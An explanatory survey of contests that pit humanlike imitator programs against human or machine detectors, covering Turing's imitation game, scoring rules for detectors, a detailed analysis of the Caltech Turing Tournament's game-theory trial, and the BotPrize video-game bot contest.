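# Contests between imitators and detectors as a way to measure how humanlike AI behaves

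## What a contest between imitators and detectors is

A contest between imitators and detectors is a way to measure how closely a machine's behaviour resembles that of people. Some entrants submit imitators, which are programs that produce behaviour or text meant to pass as human. Others enter as detectors, which may be programs or people, and judge whether each item in a mixture came from a human or a machine. In a two-sided tournament both groups compete, and each side's score depends on how well it does against the other. The social scientists Jasmina Arifovic and Richard McKelvey proposed a tournament of this kind in 2002 for models of how people learn to play simple games. Versions have since appeared in video games, trials of AI-text detectors and research on social media bots.

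### Turing's game and its judge

All these contests descend from the imitation game, which the mathematician Alan Turing proposed in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) to replace the question of whether machines can think. An interrogator (C) exchanges typed messages with a man (A) and a woman (B), who are out of sight, and must then say which is the woman. A tries to make the interrogator answer wrongly, and B tries to help the interrogator. Then a machine takes A's place. Turing asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often with the machine as with the man, so the original game already compared the machine's success with a man's success at the same deception.

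Turing set the machine a demanding task but did not want an expert judge. He predicted that in about fifty years "an average interrogator" would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes of questions. Temtsin and Bartneck (2026), in *Turing's First Imitation Game*, find the same preference for non-expert judges in his other versions of the test. In a chess version from 1948, the judge and the human contestant were both to be "rather poor" players, and in 1952 Turing wanted a jury with no expertise about machines. None of these designs includes a way to measure how well the judge can tell a machine from a human.

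That is a problem if one wants to learn something about the machine. As *Beyond pass or fail* (2026) points out, an interrogator may fail to tell machine from human because the two really are alike, or because the interrogator is not up to the job, and standard Turing tests run these possibilities together. The two-sided design deals with this by making the judge a competitor. Arifovic, McKelvey and Pevnitskaya (2006), in *An initial implementation of the Turing tournament*, replaced the interrogator with detector programs, scored them against the known origin of the data, and let the most accurate one rank the imitators. A careless judge then loses, and anyone who spots a new giveaway has a reason to enter a detector that uses it. (If every detector is poor, the best of them is poor too. No scoring rule can repair that.)

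### The parts of a contest

Every such contest needs a task, a human baseline, imitators, detectors, a scoring rule and an order of moves. The task determines the unit a detector judges, called a record, which could be a table of moves, a text, a chat or an account's posts. It also determines how much information the detector gets. Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, notes that extending a text cannot make the best possible detector worse, though it might not make it better.

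The human baseline is the set of real human records that the organisers mix with the imitations. The choice of baseline affects how easily an imitation passes. Turing's 1948 chess program was meant to play "a not very bad game", which could pass beside a weak player's but would presumably look odd beside a master's. Choosing a baseline is harder for prose because there is no standard human writer. Two of Schnell's cases, a mathematician proving a lemma and a schoolchild taking an examination, are not samples from one stable source.

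The order of moves determines what each side has seen before it commits to a move. Turing's interrogator could choose each question based on the previous answer, whereas a detector given a finished essay can't ask anything. Schnell shows that being able to ask questions can only help the best possible judge. Imitators have an advantage if they can practise against the detectors before submitting, and detectors have one if their makers can train them on the imitators' output. *The Many Challenges of Human-Like Agents in Virtual Game Environments* (2025) recommends deliberately repeating a cycle of improving the bots until the detector takes them for people and then retraining the detector. A single-round contest measures the two sides at only one point in that process.

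Many evaluations are one-sided, meaning that only the detectors or only the imitators compete. In some, the imitations are fixed. *Who Writes What* (2025), for instance, follows the method of RAID, a benchmark for comparing AI-text detectors, and its machine texts cannot react to the detectors under test. In others, the judges are fixed, as in the Loebner Prize, an annual Turing test that began in 1991. One-sided designs are easier to run and repeat, but they don't show how a detector that succeeds on old texts would fare against someone who had studied it, or whether a better judge would have caught an imitator that fooled a panel of volunteers.

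A drawback of the two-sided design is that scores depend on who takes part. Hernández-Orallo (2016), in *AI Evaluation*, sorts behavioural tests of AI into discrimination by or against humans, benchmarks of set problems, and confrontation between peers, where a result is relative to the other participants, as a chess rating is. He puts the Loebner Prize under human discrimination. A two-sided tournament belongs partly under peer confrontation.

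### Scoring a detector

Most detectors output the probability that a machine produced a given record. For example, a detector might receive five records, two machine-made and three human, and output a probability for each.

| Record | True source | Stated probability of machine | Probability given to the truth | Logarithm of that | Squared gap from the truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | machine | 0.9 | 0.9 | −0.105 | 0.01 |
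| B | machine | 0.4 | 0.4 | −0.916 | 0.36 |
| C | human | 0.6 | 0.4 | −0.916 | 0.36 |
| D | human | 0.2 | 0.8 | −0.223 | 0.04 |
| E | human | 0.1 | 0.9 | −0.105 | 0.01 |
| Mean | | | | −0.453 | 0.156 |

The log score is the average natural logarithm of the probability given to the truth. Here it is −0.453, which is better than the −0.693 a detector would get by always answering one half. A perfect detector scores 0. Some papers, including *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025), drop the minus sign and treat the score as a penalty. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the truth, where the truth is 1 for a machine and 0 for a human. Here it is 0.156, compared with 0 for a perfect detector and 0.25 for one that always answers one half.

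Both scores are strictly proper, meaning that a detector gets its best expected score only by reporting its actual estimate. Suppose a detector estimates a 70% chance that a record is machine-made and reports a probability q. Its expected log score is 0.7 ln q + 0.3 ln(1 − q). The slope, 0.7/q − 0.3/(1 − q), is zero only at q = 0.7, where the score is highest. If the organisers had instead used the absolute difference between q and the truth, the expected difference would be 0.7(1 − q) + 0.3q, or 0.7 − 0.4q. This is smallest at q = 1, so the detector would do best by claiming a certainty it does not have. The meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed his score in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950) because weather forecasters faced the same temptation to misreport their estimates for a better score. His original formula adds the squared differences for rain and for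 no rain, so it runs from 0 to 2 and gives double the modern figure.

The two scores penalize confident mistakes differently. A second detector might give the truth a probability of 0.99 on four records and 0.001 on the fifth. Its Brier score is 0.200, better than the 0.25 for always answering one half. Its log score is −1.390, about twice as bad as the −0.693 for always answering one half. Both results are valid, and the choice of score depends on how heavily one confident mistake should be penalized.

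AUC ("area under the curve") depends only on the order of the probabilities, not their size. It is the chance that a detector rates a randomly chosen machine record as more machine-like than a randomly chosen human one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. The five records form six machine–human pairs. The detector orders five of these pairs correctly and gets B and C the wrong way round, so its AUC is 5/6, or 0.833. Halving every probability in the third column leaves the order and the AUC unchanged, but worsens the log score to −0.584 and the Brier score to 0.209. A detector can therefore rank records well while giving poor probabilities.

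Anyone who has to act on a detector's output also needs a threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, the detector flags A and C. Record C is a false positive, a human record wrongly judged to be machine-made, and the false positive rate is one in three. With a threshold of 0.7, it flags only A and produces no false positives. Real detectors can be very sensitive to this choice. *Who Writes What* reports that GLTR, an openly available detector, flagged 99.3% of human texts at a threshold of 0.5 and 0.05% at 0.95. The study therefore set each detector's threshold to give a 5% false positive rate before comparing accuracy.

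Even a carefully set threshold may not carry over to other people's writing. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) found that thresholds with a 1% false positive rate on benchmark text had higher rates on web pages, though its counting method tends to overestimate them. In a 2023 experiment that Schnell recounts, Weixin Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors on 91 English essays by non-native speakers and found an average false positive rate of 61.3%.

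How often a detector's flags are right also depends on the base rate, the share of machine records in the set, which is two in five in the example. Schnell works through a case in which a detector catches 95% of AI-written essays and wrongly flags 5% of human ones. Among 10,000 essays of which 1% are AI-written, it flags 95 of the 100 AI essays and 495 of the 9,900 human ones, so a flag is right only about 16% of the time. If half the essays are AI-written, the same detector's flags are right 95% of the time.

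The base rate also affects the scores. If nine records in ten are machine-made, a detector that always answers 0.9 gets a Brier score of 0.09 and a log score of −0.325. These are better than the scores of the detector in the table, even though that detector has some ability to tell the records apart. Log and Brier scores from contests with different mixtures are therefore not directly comparable. AUC does not have this problem, since any constant answer gets 0.5.

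### What "humanlike" means here

In the sense these contests measure, an imitator is humanlike if the detectors that entered have difficulty telling its records of a chosen kind from those of a chosen group of people. In the example, the detector gave record B, which came from a machine, a 0.6 chance of being human, and record C, which came from a person, a 0.4 chance. A better detector might have given C the higher chance, even with B unchanged.

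Humanlikeness is a different property from intelligence. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025) describes even Turing's game as "not a direct test of intelligence, but a test of humanlikeness". According to *Learning to Play* (2026), some human behaviour is unintelligent, and some intelligent behaviour, such as fast and faultless arithmetic, is not human. The program that won the first Loebner Prize misled its judges partly by imitating typing errors. Turing had anticipated that a machine might give itself away by its "deadly accuracy" at sums and would have to put in mistakes. In his specimen dialogue, the respondent is asked to add 34957 to 70764, pauses for about thirty seconds and answers 105621, which is 100 too low.

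Failing the imitation game is also weak evidence that a machine is unintelligent. Turing granted that a machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking but is very different from what a person does. He called this objection "a very strong one" and replied only that it need not trouble anyone if a machine does succeed at the game.

For the same reason, humanlikeness is separate from skill. *Normality and the Turing Test* (2025) argues that Turing's target was average human intelligence, not exceptional intelligence. An imitator that plays far better or behaves far more ethically than the people in the baseline is easy to pick out. If people in a bargaining game cheat their partners in a fifth of the rounds, a good imitator has to cheat about as often and at similar moments, and a program that never cheats will stand out. A high score for humanlikeness therefore doesn't show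 that a program behaves well, and in Turing's game the machine's entire task was to deceive.

These contests were originally meant to test theories of human behaviour. *The Implementation of the Turing Tournament* (Arifovic, 2005) presents the tournament as a way to encourage better models of how experimental subjects act. A model may match people's average choices and still produce sequences of moves that no group of people would produce. If a detector catches this, the modeller gets a clue about what the model is missing. Researchers who want to use language models in place of human subjects similarly need to know whether the models' answers would pass unnoticed among human ones, and for which people.

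Other organisers care mainly about the detectors, because they want to find machine accounts and machine-written texts. *The Many Challenges of Human-Like Agents in Virtual Game Environments* lists fake information, identity checks and scams among the uses of detection. A contest gives these organisers records whose origin is known, which ordinary life does not. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) could measure false positives on essays submitted before the release of ChatGPT, but it could not estimate how many AI-written essays its detectors missed, because nobody knew which later applicants had used AI.

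## The Caltech Turing Tournament

By 2002 economists had several rival models of how people change their play when they repeat a game. They usually tested a model by fitting its parameters to experimental data and measuring the fit. Arifovic and McKelvey proposed a harder test, a tournament at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) in which a model has to play whole games unaided and avoid detection by programs that look for anything odd in its moves. Arifovic and colleagues set out the rules and report a single trial run. They and their associates supplied all the entries, so the trial is better evidence about the method than about the models.

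### The rules

An imitator (the organisers' word was "emulator") is a program that takes the payoff table of a two-player game and outputs a table of moves, with a row for each player and a column for each round. Player 1 faces player 2, player 3 faces player 4, and so on. Each table of moves is one record. A detector takes the payoff table and a record, and outputs a probability that humans produced the record.

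The organisers pick the games and collect human play only after entrants have submitted their programs, so nobody can store human records in advance and play them back. Entrants know how many players and rounds there will be, but not the payoffs or how many human and machine records the detectors will see.

Each imitator then produces one record for each game, and each detector judges every record, one at a time. The detector's result is its average log score:

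v = (1/DJ) Σ ln z

Here J is the number of games, D is the number of records per game, and z is the probability that the detector assigned to the correct answer. The organisers repeat the machine play and the judging, average the results, and stop once the best detector and the best imitator are each ahead of its runner-up at the 95% significance level.

The detector with the highest average score wins. The winning imitator is the one whose records that detector scored worst on, meaning the one it judged most human. Arifovic and colleagues prefer this rule to averaging over all detectors, because many poor detectors can outweigh a good one in an average. They also saw a drawback, which is that the rule favors an imitator that shares the winning detector's logic.

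The organisers entered a baseline detector that always gives a probability of one half, which scores −0.693. If no other detector beats it, the imitators' results mean little.

Each repetition under the stopping rule has the imitators play again but reuses the same human records, so no number of repetitions can show whether a different group of students would have produced a different winner. Testing for significance after every repetition also makes a lucky winner more likely than the 95% level suggests. The trial had only one repetition, so the rule was never used.

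### Eight games

The human records came from experiments that McKelvey and the economist Thomas Palfrey had already run, two with students at Pasadena City College and one at Caltech. One experiment had 14 subjects and the others had 16. Each subject played eight games of 50 rounds and changed partners only between games. Subjects saw the whole payoff table, and after each round they learned their partner's choice and both payoffs.

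In some of the games, cooperation can benefit both players but is risky. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players earn 8 each if both cooperate and 2 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 9 and the other player earns 1. Arifovic and colleagues' payoff table for this game has a misprint; Hanaki, Sethi and colleagues (2002) give the right figures in *Learning Strategies*. In the smaller of two Stag Hunt games, a player can take a safe 3 or try for 6, which requires the partner to try as well. The larger Stag Hunt has three options. In Chicken, the players earn 5 each if both hold back and 1 each if both push. If only one pushes, that player earns 6.

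In the Ultimatum game, one player proposes a split of 6 and the other decides which splits to refuse. A refusal leaves both with nothing. In the Centipede game, players can take the larger share of a pot or let it grow. In the Ochs game, the row player has a reason to match the column player's choice, while the column player has a reason to avoid a match. The eighth game, Battle of the Sexes, decided much of the contest.

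### The entrants

Four of the imitators were learning models from the economics literature. They differ in what a player remembers:

- **Cournot** plays the best response to the partner's last move.
- **Fictitious play** plays the best response to the partner's average behaviour so far.
- **Reinforcement** keeps a running score for each move and picks moves in proportion to their scores. Scores fade by 10% a round. The move just made gets 90% of the reward, and the other moves share the rest.
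- **EWA** (experience-weighted attraction) also credits the moves that the player did not make. In the version entered, such a move got a fifth of the payoff it would have brought. The chance of choosing move j is exp(λA_j) divided by the sum of the same expression over all moves, where A_j is the move's score and λ, here 0.35, sets how strongly the player favours high scores.

The organisers took the parameters of the last two models from other studies and did not tune them to these games, so a poor result for EWA here does not refute the model.

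Svetlana Pevnitskaya wrote a fifth program, Alg1. It searches the payoff table for an outcome that is good for both players, tries to coordinate on it, and punishes a partner who deviates. Brian Rogers, a research assistant, wrote Alg2, which usually aims for the best joint outcome if there is one but adds random mistakes. The organisers also entered a program that moves at random and several mixtures in which different players follow different rules.

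The detectors were simple. Fast Convergence classified a record as human if both players settled on the same move more than 90% of the time. High Payoffs treated large earnings as a sign of a human player. Payoff Change compared earnings in the first 12 rounds with those in the last 12 and treated a larger change as a sign of a human player. High Payoffs and Payoff Change ranked the records against one another, which seems to conflict with the rule that a detector works on one record at a time. The Coordination detector, also by Pevnitskaya, measured how well the players coordinated and returned one half for games where it found nothing to coordinate on. The Dates detector used the time stamps on the files and ignored the moves.

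### Taking turns in Battle of the Sexes

In Battle of the Sexes, the row player earns 18 and the column player 6 if both choose the first option. If both choose the second, the payoffs are 6 and 18. If they choose differently, each gets 3. Both matching outcomes are Nash equilibria, meaning that neither player can gain by changing their choice alone. In a third equilibrium, both players randomise and earn only 5.5 each on average.

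People did better by choosing one player's favourite in odd rounds and the other's in even rounds, which gives 12 each. Hanaki and colleagues, who started from these results, reported that most human pairs came close to 12 each.

The standard models can't do this. In the Cournot model, for example, each player chooses the best response to the other's last move. If a pair matches in the first round, both players therefore repeat the same choice in every later round. If they don't match, each switches to the option the other has just left, so they miss each other in all 50 rounds. The eight Cournot pairs averaged 6.75 for the row player and 12.75 for the column player, with standard deviations of 4.44 and 6.83. Exactly these figures would result if one pair stuck at the row player's favourite, five stuck at the column player's, and two missed each other in every round.

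Fictitious play also tends to lock into repeating the same move. Reinforcement and EWA are less rigid, but they too score individual moves and cannot represent a plan such as "the opposite of last time". Their payoffs varied widely and were well away from 12 each.

### A narrow win and a clear one

The Coordination detector won the trial with a score of −0.684, and the detector that always answers one half came second with −0.693. The winner gave the correct answer a probability of only 50.5% on average (geometric mean), so it was close to useless as a general detector of machines.

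Its scores by game are much more uneven than that. It got −0.28 in Battle of the Sexes, −0.39 in the Prisoner's Dilemma and −0.57 in the larger Stag Hunt. In the smaller Stag Hunt it got −1.45, far worse than always answering one half. This was presumably because many machines also settled on the outcome that is best for both players, and the detector counted this as a sign of a human. The loss in that game cancelled nearly all its gains in the other three. In the remaining four games it answered one half.

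In Battle of the Sexes the detector did separate people from most of the machines. The probabilities below follow from its published log scores.

| Record | Log score | Probability of human |
|---|---|---|
| Caltech students | −0.01 | 99% |
| Pasadena, first group | −0.06 | 94% |
| Pasadena, second group | −0.02 | 98% |
| Random moves | −0.21 | 19% |
| Cournot | −0.04 | 4% |
| Fictitious play | −0.04 | 4% |
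| Reinforcement | −0.12 | 11% |
| EWA | −0.06 | 6% |
| Alg1 | −3.22 | 96% |
| Alg2 | −0.78 | 54% |

The detector gave Alg1 a probability of e^−3.22, or 0.04, of being a machine, and therefore a 96% probability of being human. These ten records form 21 pairs of one machine and one human group, and the detector ordered 20 of them correctly, for an AUC of 0.95. In the other pair, it rated Alg1 more likely to be human than the first Pasadena group.

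The detector's score on Alg1 averaged −1.956 over all eight games, which made Alg1 the winning imitator by a wide margin. Alg2 came second at −1.100, followed by Cournot and fictitious play at about −0.76. Arifovic and colleagues attribute Alg1's win largely to Battle of the Sexes, but their figures suggest that it fooled the detector just as badly in both Stag Hunts and the Prisoner's Dilemma. In four games the detector answered with a probability of one half, scoring −0.693 each time, and its worst score in any game was −3.219. The average could reach −1.956 only if Alg1 drew that worst score in each of the other four games.

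### More cooperative than people

Alg1's play did not look much like a person's. The next table gives the average payoff per round, adding both players together.

| Game | Caltech | Pasadena 1 | Pasadena 2 | Cournot | Fictitious play | Reinforcement | EWA | Alg1 | Alg2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ochs | 12.72 | 10.47 | 12.08 | 11.96 | 8.92 | 11.02 | 12.84 | 16.00 | 9.17 |
| Stag Hunt, small | 11.88 | 10.19 | 9.68 | 9.25 | 11.17 | 8.05 | 8.03 | 12.00 | 10.47 |
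| Stag Hunt, large | 9.96 | 8.10 | 9.28 | 5.38 | 6.46 | 6.86 | 6.49 | 10.00 | 9.15 |
| Ultimatum | 4.16 | 4.90 | 4.67 | 6.00 | 6.00 | 5.26 | 4.53 | 6.00 | 4.59 |
| Centipede | 36.69 | 22.77 | 23.13 | 5.21 | 11.03 | 36.16 | 39.90 | 60.00 | 35.61 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 15.05 | 10.77 | 12.20 | 4.06 | 4.06 | 8.66 | 8.01 | 16.00 | 10.92 |
| Battle of the Sexes | 21.66 | 17.57 | 18.38 | 19.50 | 23.46 | 17.21 | 10.41 | 24.00 | 14.33 |
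| Chicken | 9.40 | 8.95 | 8.34 | 6.50 | 6.50 | 7.65 | 7.00 | 9.02 | 7.54 |

(In Battle of the Sexes the published totals for fictitious play and reinforcement have changed places. The figures here are the sums of the two players' payoffs.)

Alg1 earned more than any human group in seven of the eight games. Its players cooperated in every round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, earning 8 each. The Caltech students came close, with 7.46 and 7.60, but the Pasadena students earned between 5 and 6.2. In the Ultimatum game, people gave up money by refusing uneven splits and ended with row and column payoffs only about 0.4 apart, while Alg1's players agreed on 4 and 2 every time.

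The standard deviations of the payoffs distinguish Alg1 from humans even more clearly. In the same seven games, Alg1's were zero for both players, so every pair earned the same payoffs. No human group did that in any game. A detector that checked for identical payoffs across pairs would have caught Alg1 seven times out of eight, but nobody had entered one.

Payoff Change still identified Alg1 as a machine. Alg1's players coordinate from the start and their earnings hardly change afterwards, so that detector scored −0.02 on Alg1 and gave it about a 2% chance of being human. In Battle of the Sexes, one detector therefore gave Alg1 a 96% chance of being a group of people and another gave it a 99% chance of being a machine, but the rules counted only the first result.

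Pevnitskaya wrote both the winning imitator and the winning detector. The paper discloses this, and the entries were only meant to test the system, so nothing about it was improper. But this is the case the organisers had warned of, in which an imitator wins because it shares the detector's idea of what people do. Both programs treat coordination as the mark of a human. The trial also lacked the safeguard of collecting human data after the entries were in, and Alg1 and Alg2 were designed around features seen in the experimental data.

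### Other scoring rules, other winners

Arifovic and colleagues also rescored the detectors using a minimax rule, which ranks first the detector whose worst single score is least bad, and a median rule, which ranks first the one with the best median score across the eight games.

| Detector | Median game | Worst score | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination | −0.693 | −3.219 | −0.684 |
| Always one half | −0.693 | −0.693 | −0.693 |
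| Payoff Change | −0.670 | −4.605 | −0.742 |
| Fast Convergence | −0.812 | −1.609 | −0.830 |
| High Payoffs | −0.843 | −4.60 | −0.908 |
| Dates | −1.124 | −1.609 | −0.968 |

Each rule has a different winner. Coordination has the best mean, the detector that always answers one half wins under minimax, and Payoff Change has the best median. The minimax result was close to inevitable, because a rival could win only by answering on the correct side of one half for every record.

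For the imitators, the organisers tried a plain average over all detectors, an average weighted by the detectors' accuracy, and a median across games. Alg1 came first under the plain average and the median, but Alg2 beat it under the weighted average. The organisers concluded that the results were robust, which looks too strong, because Alg1's lead in the plain average depends on High Payoffs, a detector that mistakes large earnings for a sign of being human and scored −4.40 on Alg1. Without that detector, Alg2 leads, −1.12 to −0.80.

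The organisers also did not trace how a different winning detector would have affected the imitator prize. Under the median rule, the winning detector would have been Payoff Change. Alg2 would then have won the imitator prize with a score of −1.81, and Alg1 and Cournot would have tied for last among the seven programs with published scores. Under the minimax rule, all the imitators would have tied.

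### A constant answer that beats every detector

Always answering one half is a low bar, because the two kinds of records were far from equally common. The trial used 20 records for each game, of which 10 appear in the published results, and three of those are human. The Dates detector makes it possible to check that the other ten were all machine records. In Battle of the Sexes it scored −0.22 on each human record and −1.61 on each machine record shown, with an average of −1.401 over all 20. If h is the human share, then

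−0.223h − 1.609(1 − h) = −1.401

which gives h = 0.15, or 3 in 20.

A detector that ignored the moves and always answered "15% human" would therefore have scored

0.15 ln 0.15 + 0.85 ln 0.85 = −0.285 − 0.138 = −0.42

This is far better than the winning −0.684. The Coordination detector beat −0.42 only in Battle of the Sexes and the Prisoner's Dilemma.

The rules kept the numbers secret, so an outside entrant could not have worked this out exactly, but a rough guess would have been enough. Human experiments cost money and adding another program costs almost nothing, so an entrant could reasonably expect machines to outnumber people. Answering 30% human every time would have scored −0.48. It would also have spoiled the imitators' contest by giving every imitator the same score. Using equal numbers of human and machine records, or giving the two kinds equal total weight, would close the loophole.

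### Flaws found in testing

The organisers had already fixed some problems. In an earlier version, each file held a player group's moves in all eight games, and a detector gave one verdict per file. The Coordination detector, which looked mainly at the coordination game, won that version with 16.5 points out of 18. The organisers then required a separate probability for each game, and the same approach scored almost the same as always answering one half.

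The earlier score was not obviously the misleading one. A detector trying to tell whether a source is human should use whichever game reveals this, and a pooled judgement over eight games allows that. Separate verdicts measure how recognisable the source is in each game alone. A model of human learning should pass both tests.

The detector Dates split the files into two groups by their time stamps and called the smaller group human. The organisers added it only to test their software, and it had the worst average score. But if the stamps had separated the human files from the imitators' files more cleanly, Dates could have won without using any of the moves, and it would then have ranked the imitators by when their files were saved. In the later version, all files carry the same time stamp.

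### Programs that met only other programs

No imitator ever played against a person. The human records came from games between people, and the machine records came from games between programs, which were either copies of a single program or, in the mixtures, players that followed different rules. Alg1 coordinates perfectly only when its partner interprets the payoff table the same way and never hesitates, and the trial could not test how it would play with a partner who hesitated.

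The three human groups also differed considerably from one another. In the Centipede game, the Caltech students earned a combined 36.69 per round, while each Pasadena group earned about 23. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the first Pasadena group earned 10.77, which is closer to the random-move program's 10.17 than to Caltech's 15.05. Alg2 earned 10.92, which falls between the two Pasadena groups. With only three groups, a detector has little chance to learn how widely people vary, and one designed with Caltech students in mind might judge an imitator that perfectly matched Pasadena students to be unlike a human.

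Shachat and Swarthout (2008), in *Learning about Learning in Games through Experimental Control of Strategic Interdependence*, had people play against learning algorithms. By their standard, which is much like the tournament's, a model is true if human-against-computer play is indistinguishable from human-against-human play. They first estimated the parameters of a reinforcement model and of EWA from records of human pairs. New subjects then played each other for 23 rounds. From round 24, each unknowingly played an algorithm that had been following the moves and updating its scores from the start. The algorithm's choice appeared only after both people had chosen, so the timing of play could not reveal the switch.

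They used two games in which the best plan is to be unpredictable. In one, a pursuer tries to match an evader's choice of left or right. In the other, each player chooses between a safe payoff of 1 and a gamble that pays 2 or nothing. They also ran the usual simulations, with each model playing itself.

In the simulations, the models' average choices came close to people's, although they varied less from pair to pair. In both simulated and human pairs, the two partners' rates of choosing left were mostly unrelated. But when the algorithms played against people, they shifted towards the best reply to whichever option the person favoured. The correlation between the two players was statistically significant in four of the six combinations of game, role and algorithm, and the relationship was nearly linear in three of those four. The people mostly played the same way whether they faced a person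 or a program.

The algorithms shifted their play too little to profit from it. When one person in the second game took the safe option every time, the reinforcement model gave the best reply only about 70% of the time. The algorithms did not earn significantly more than people in the same role in any of the six combinations, and in two they earned less. A detector that saw only human pairs and self-play could not have found these results.

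Older experiments that Shachat and Swarthout review point to the opposite weakness in fictitious play. In a 1967 study by David Messick, people facing a fictitious-play program earned substantially more than they could have secured by playing safe, and more still when the program remembered only five rounds. People noticed that the program was predictable. Having copies of it play each other would not reveal how easily a person can exploit it. These experiments used games of conflict with little room for cooperation, so they do not show how the algorithms would fare with a human partner in Battle of the Sexes, though the same method could easily be applied to that game.

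### The public call and the models that followed

In January 2003 Caltech opened the tournament to the public. *Turing Test Competition At CalTech* (Dodgeson, 2003), a post on the technology forum Slashdot, announced a $10,000 prize. Readers quoted the rules, which accepted programs in C, C++, Java, Perl, Mathematica and the command language of Gambit, a game-theory package, and disqualified any program that tried to read files outside its own directory. According to KurzweilAI's *Cal Tech announces Turing Tournament* (2003), entries were due by 31 May, and the organisers planned to run new human experiments afterwards, which would have restored the safeguard missing from the trial.

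No results of the public round seem to have appeared. Simon Fraser University's list of Arifovic's publications up to 2019 includes two on the tournament, the 2005 report and the 2006 paper. The journal received the 2006 paper in March 2003, before the deadline, and all the entries in the paper come from the organisers' circle. In the 2005 report, Arifovic was still planning further stages in more complicated economic settings. McKelvey had died in April 2002, before the call went out. It is unclear whether anyone entered the public round or whether it took place at all.

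Hanaki and colleagues started from the trial's findings on the Prisoner's Dilemma and Battle of the Sexes and built a model whose players learn about strategies instead of single moves. Each strategy is a small machine with at most two states. Each state prescribes a move, and the partner's last move determines which state comes next. "Tit for tat", which cooperates first and then copies the partner, is one of the 26 strategies of this kind.

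The simulated players first go through a long training phase, which stands for their life before the laboratory. A thousand of them start with no preference among the 26. A player keeps a strategy for some rounds, about 20 on average, and then updates its score:

new score = 0.9 × old score + 0.1 × average payoff while using it

Players become more likely to choose strategies that score well, and they change partners from time to time. Once their preferences settle, they play a 50-round experiment with a fixed partner. In Battle of the Sexes, four strategies come to dominate. Two switch moves every round regardless of what the partner does. The other two also alternate, but wait a round if the moves have clashed, which soon coordinates the pair. Many pairs then reach the even split that the older models fail to produce, even though each player's choices are based only on its own payoff.

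That is a real advance on the models in the trial, with some reservations. Hanaki and colleagues tried all 324 combinations in a grid of parameter values and reported the one that best fit the same four games they were trying to explain. They judged the fit by the broad pattern of payoffs and did not test the model against a detector. Arifovic and colleagues thought the model would make an excellent entrant.

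A detector might well have caught the model, because Arifovic and Ledyard (2018) argue that it alternates more than people do. In *Learning to Alternate*, they object that its training phase teaches nearly everyone to take turns. In their own experiment, 20 pairs of people played a version of Battle of the Sexes for 40 rounds. Eight pairs ended up taking turns, six settled on one player's favourite outcome, and six did neither. In another condition, where subjects could not see their partner's payoffs and the two players' payoffs were not mirror images, one pair in 20 took turns and 13 settled on a single outcome.

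To fix this, they let some simulated players start with the idea of taking turns and left the others to discover it. When a player with the idea met one without it, 91% of pairs ended up alternating, compared with 5% when neither player had it. When both had it, only 61% did, because each player started with its own favourite outcome and they kept clashing. With a suitable mixture of the two kinds of player, the model closely matched people who could not see their partner's payoffs. It was less accurate for people who could see them, as the subjects in the Caltech trial could.

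## BotPrize: players judging bots in a video game

In BotPrize, a contest that the computer scientist Philip Hingston ran every year from 2008 to 2012, the imitators fought the people who were judging them, whereas the Caltech imitators met only other programs. The contest used Unreal Tournament 2004, a commercial first-person shooter. Players see a three-dimensional arena through a character's eyes, collect weapons and health packs, and score by killing one another's characters, which return after a few seconds. Programs called bots can also control characters, and each entrant had to write a bot that people would take for a human player.

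Hingston (2009), in *A Turing Test for Computer Game Bots*, wanted to advance AI for modern games. Developers saw little need for this, and one had told him that game AI was "a solved problem". He argued that humanlike bots were worth building because people enjoy playing against them more. *A New Design for a Turing Test for Bots* (Hingston, 2010) cites an experiment with the role-playing game Neverwinter Nights in which every opponent was a program. People who believed they were playing against humans reported more enjoyment and immersion than people who knew they were playing against programs. Hingston claimed only that a bot that passed the test would appear human, not that it would be intelligent.

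### From rating forms to a judging gun

The 2008 final had five judges, five bots and five human players, known as confederates. The confederates were male computer science students of moderate skill who played normally for a small cash prize. In each ten-minute match, one judge played against one confederate and one bot, then rated both from 0 (a not very humanlike bot) to 4 (a human). All characters looked the same and had random names, chat was off, and weapons did a fifth of their normal damage so that judges had longer to watch.

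To pass, a bot needed the top rating from four of the five judges. Hingston chose this 80% threshold because judges could call both opponents human. If judges must pick one of two indistinguishable players, each gets half the votes on average, but under these rules a person could get every vote.

No bot passed in 2008, but three of the five human confederates did. The two most successful bots fooled two judges each. In 2009 Hingston altered some weapons without telling entrants how. One weapon froze its target to the floor for 30 seconds, and people quickly learned to exploit this. Each bot fooled one judge that year. In both years, every person had a higher average rating than every bot.

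Hingston redesigned the contest in 2010 to make judging part of the game, partly because the separate rooms, timed rounds and rating forms were hard to organise. Every player carried a gun with one firing mode for bots and another for humans. Using the correct mode killed the opponent and earned 10 points, compared with 1 for an ordinary kill. A player who used the wrong mode died and lost 10 points. The gun worked only once on each opponent, and both modes looked the same to onlookers.

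A player who thinks an opponent has a probability p of being a bot expects 10p − 10(1 − p), or 20p − 10, points from firing in bot mode. This is positive whenever p is above one half, so firing is worthwhile even when the player thinks a bot is only slightly more likely than a human. Hingston, however, expected players to fire only when very sure. Unlike the log score, the gun did not record how confident a player was.

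A player's humanness rating was the percentage of verdicts on that player that were "human", and the main prize required 50%. That threshold is hard to justify by Hingston's 2008 reasoning, since players could still call everyone human. A bot would be indistinguishable from people when its rating matched theirs, even if that was not 50%.

The redesign also removed the confederates. Every person now both played and judged, so the same people served as the human baseline and the detectors. The bots carried the gun too, and Hingston planned an informal side contest for the bot that best identified other players. Game companies need such detectors to catch bots that collect in-game currency for sale. Having bots judge as well as imitate made BotPrize close to a two-sided tournament, although the main prize still went only to imitators.

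| Year | Judging | Best entrant | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | Form after the match | 2 of 5 judges fooled | 3 of 5 passed |
| 2009 | Form after the match | 1 judge fooled | All rated above all bots |
| 2010 | Judging gun | 31.8% | 35.5% to 80.0% |
| 2011 | Judging gun | 37.5% | |
| 2012 | Judging gun | 52.2% | 40% on average, 53.3% at most |

(The 2011 figure comes from the technology site New Atlas.)

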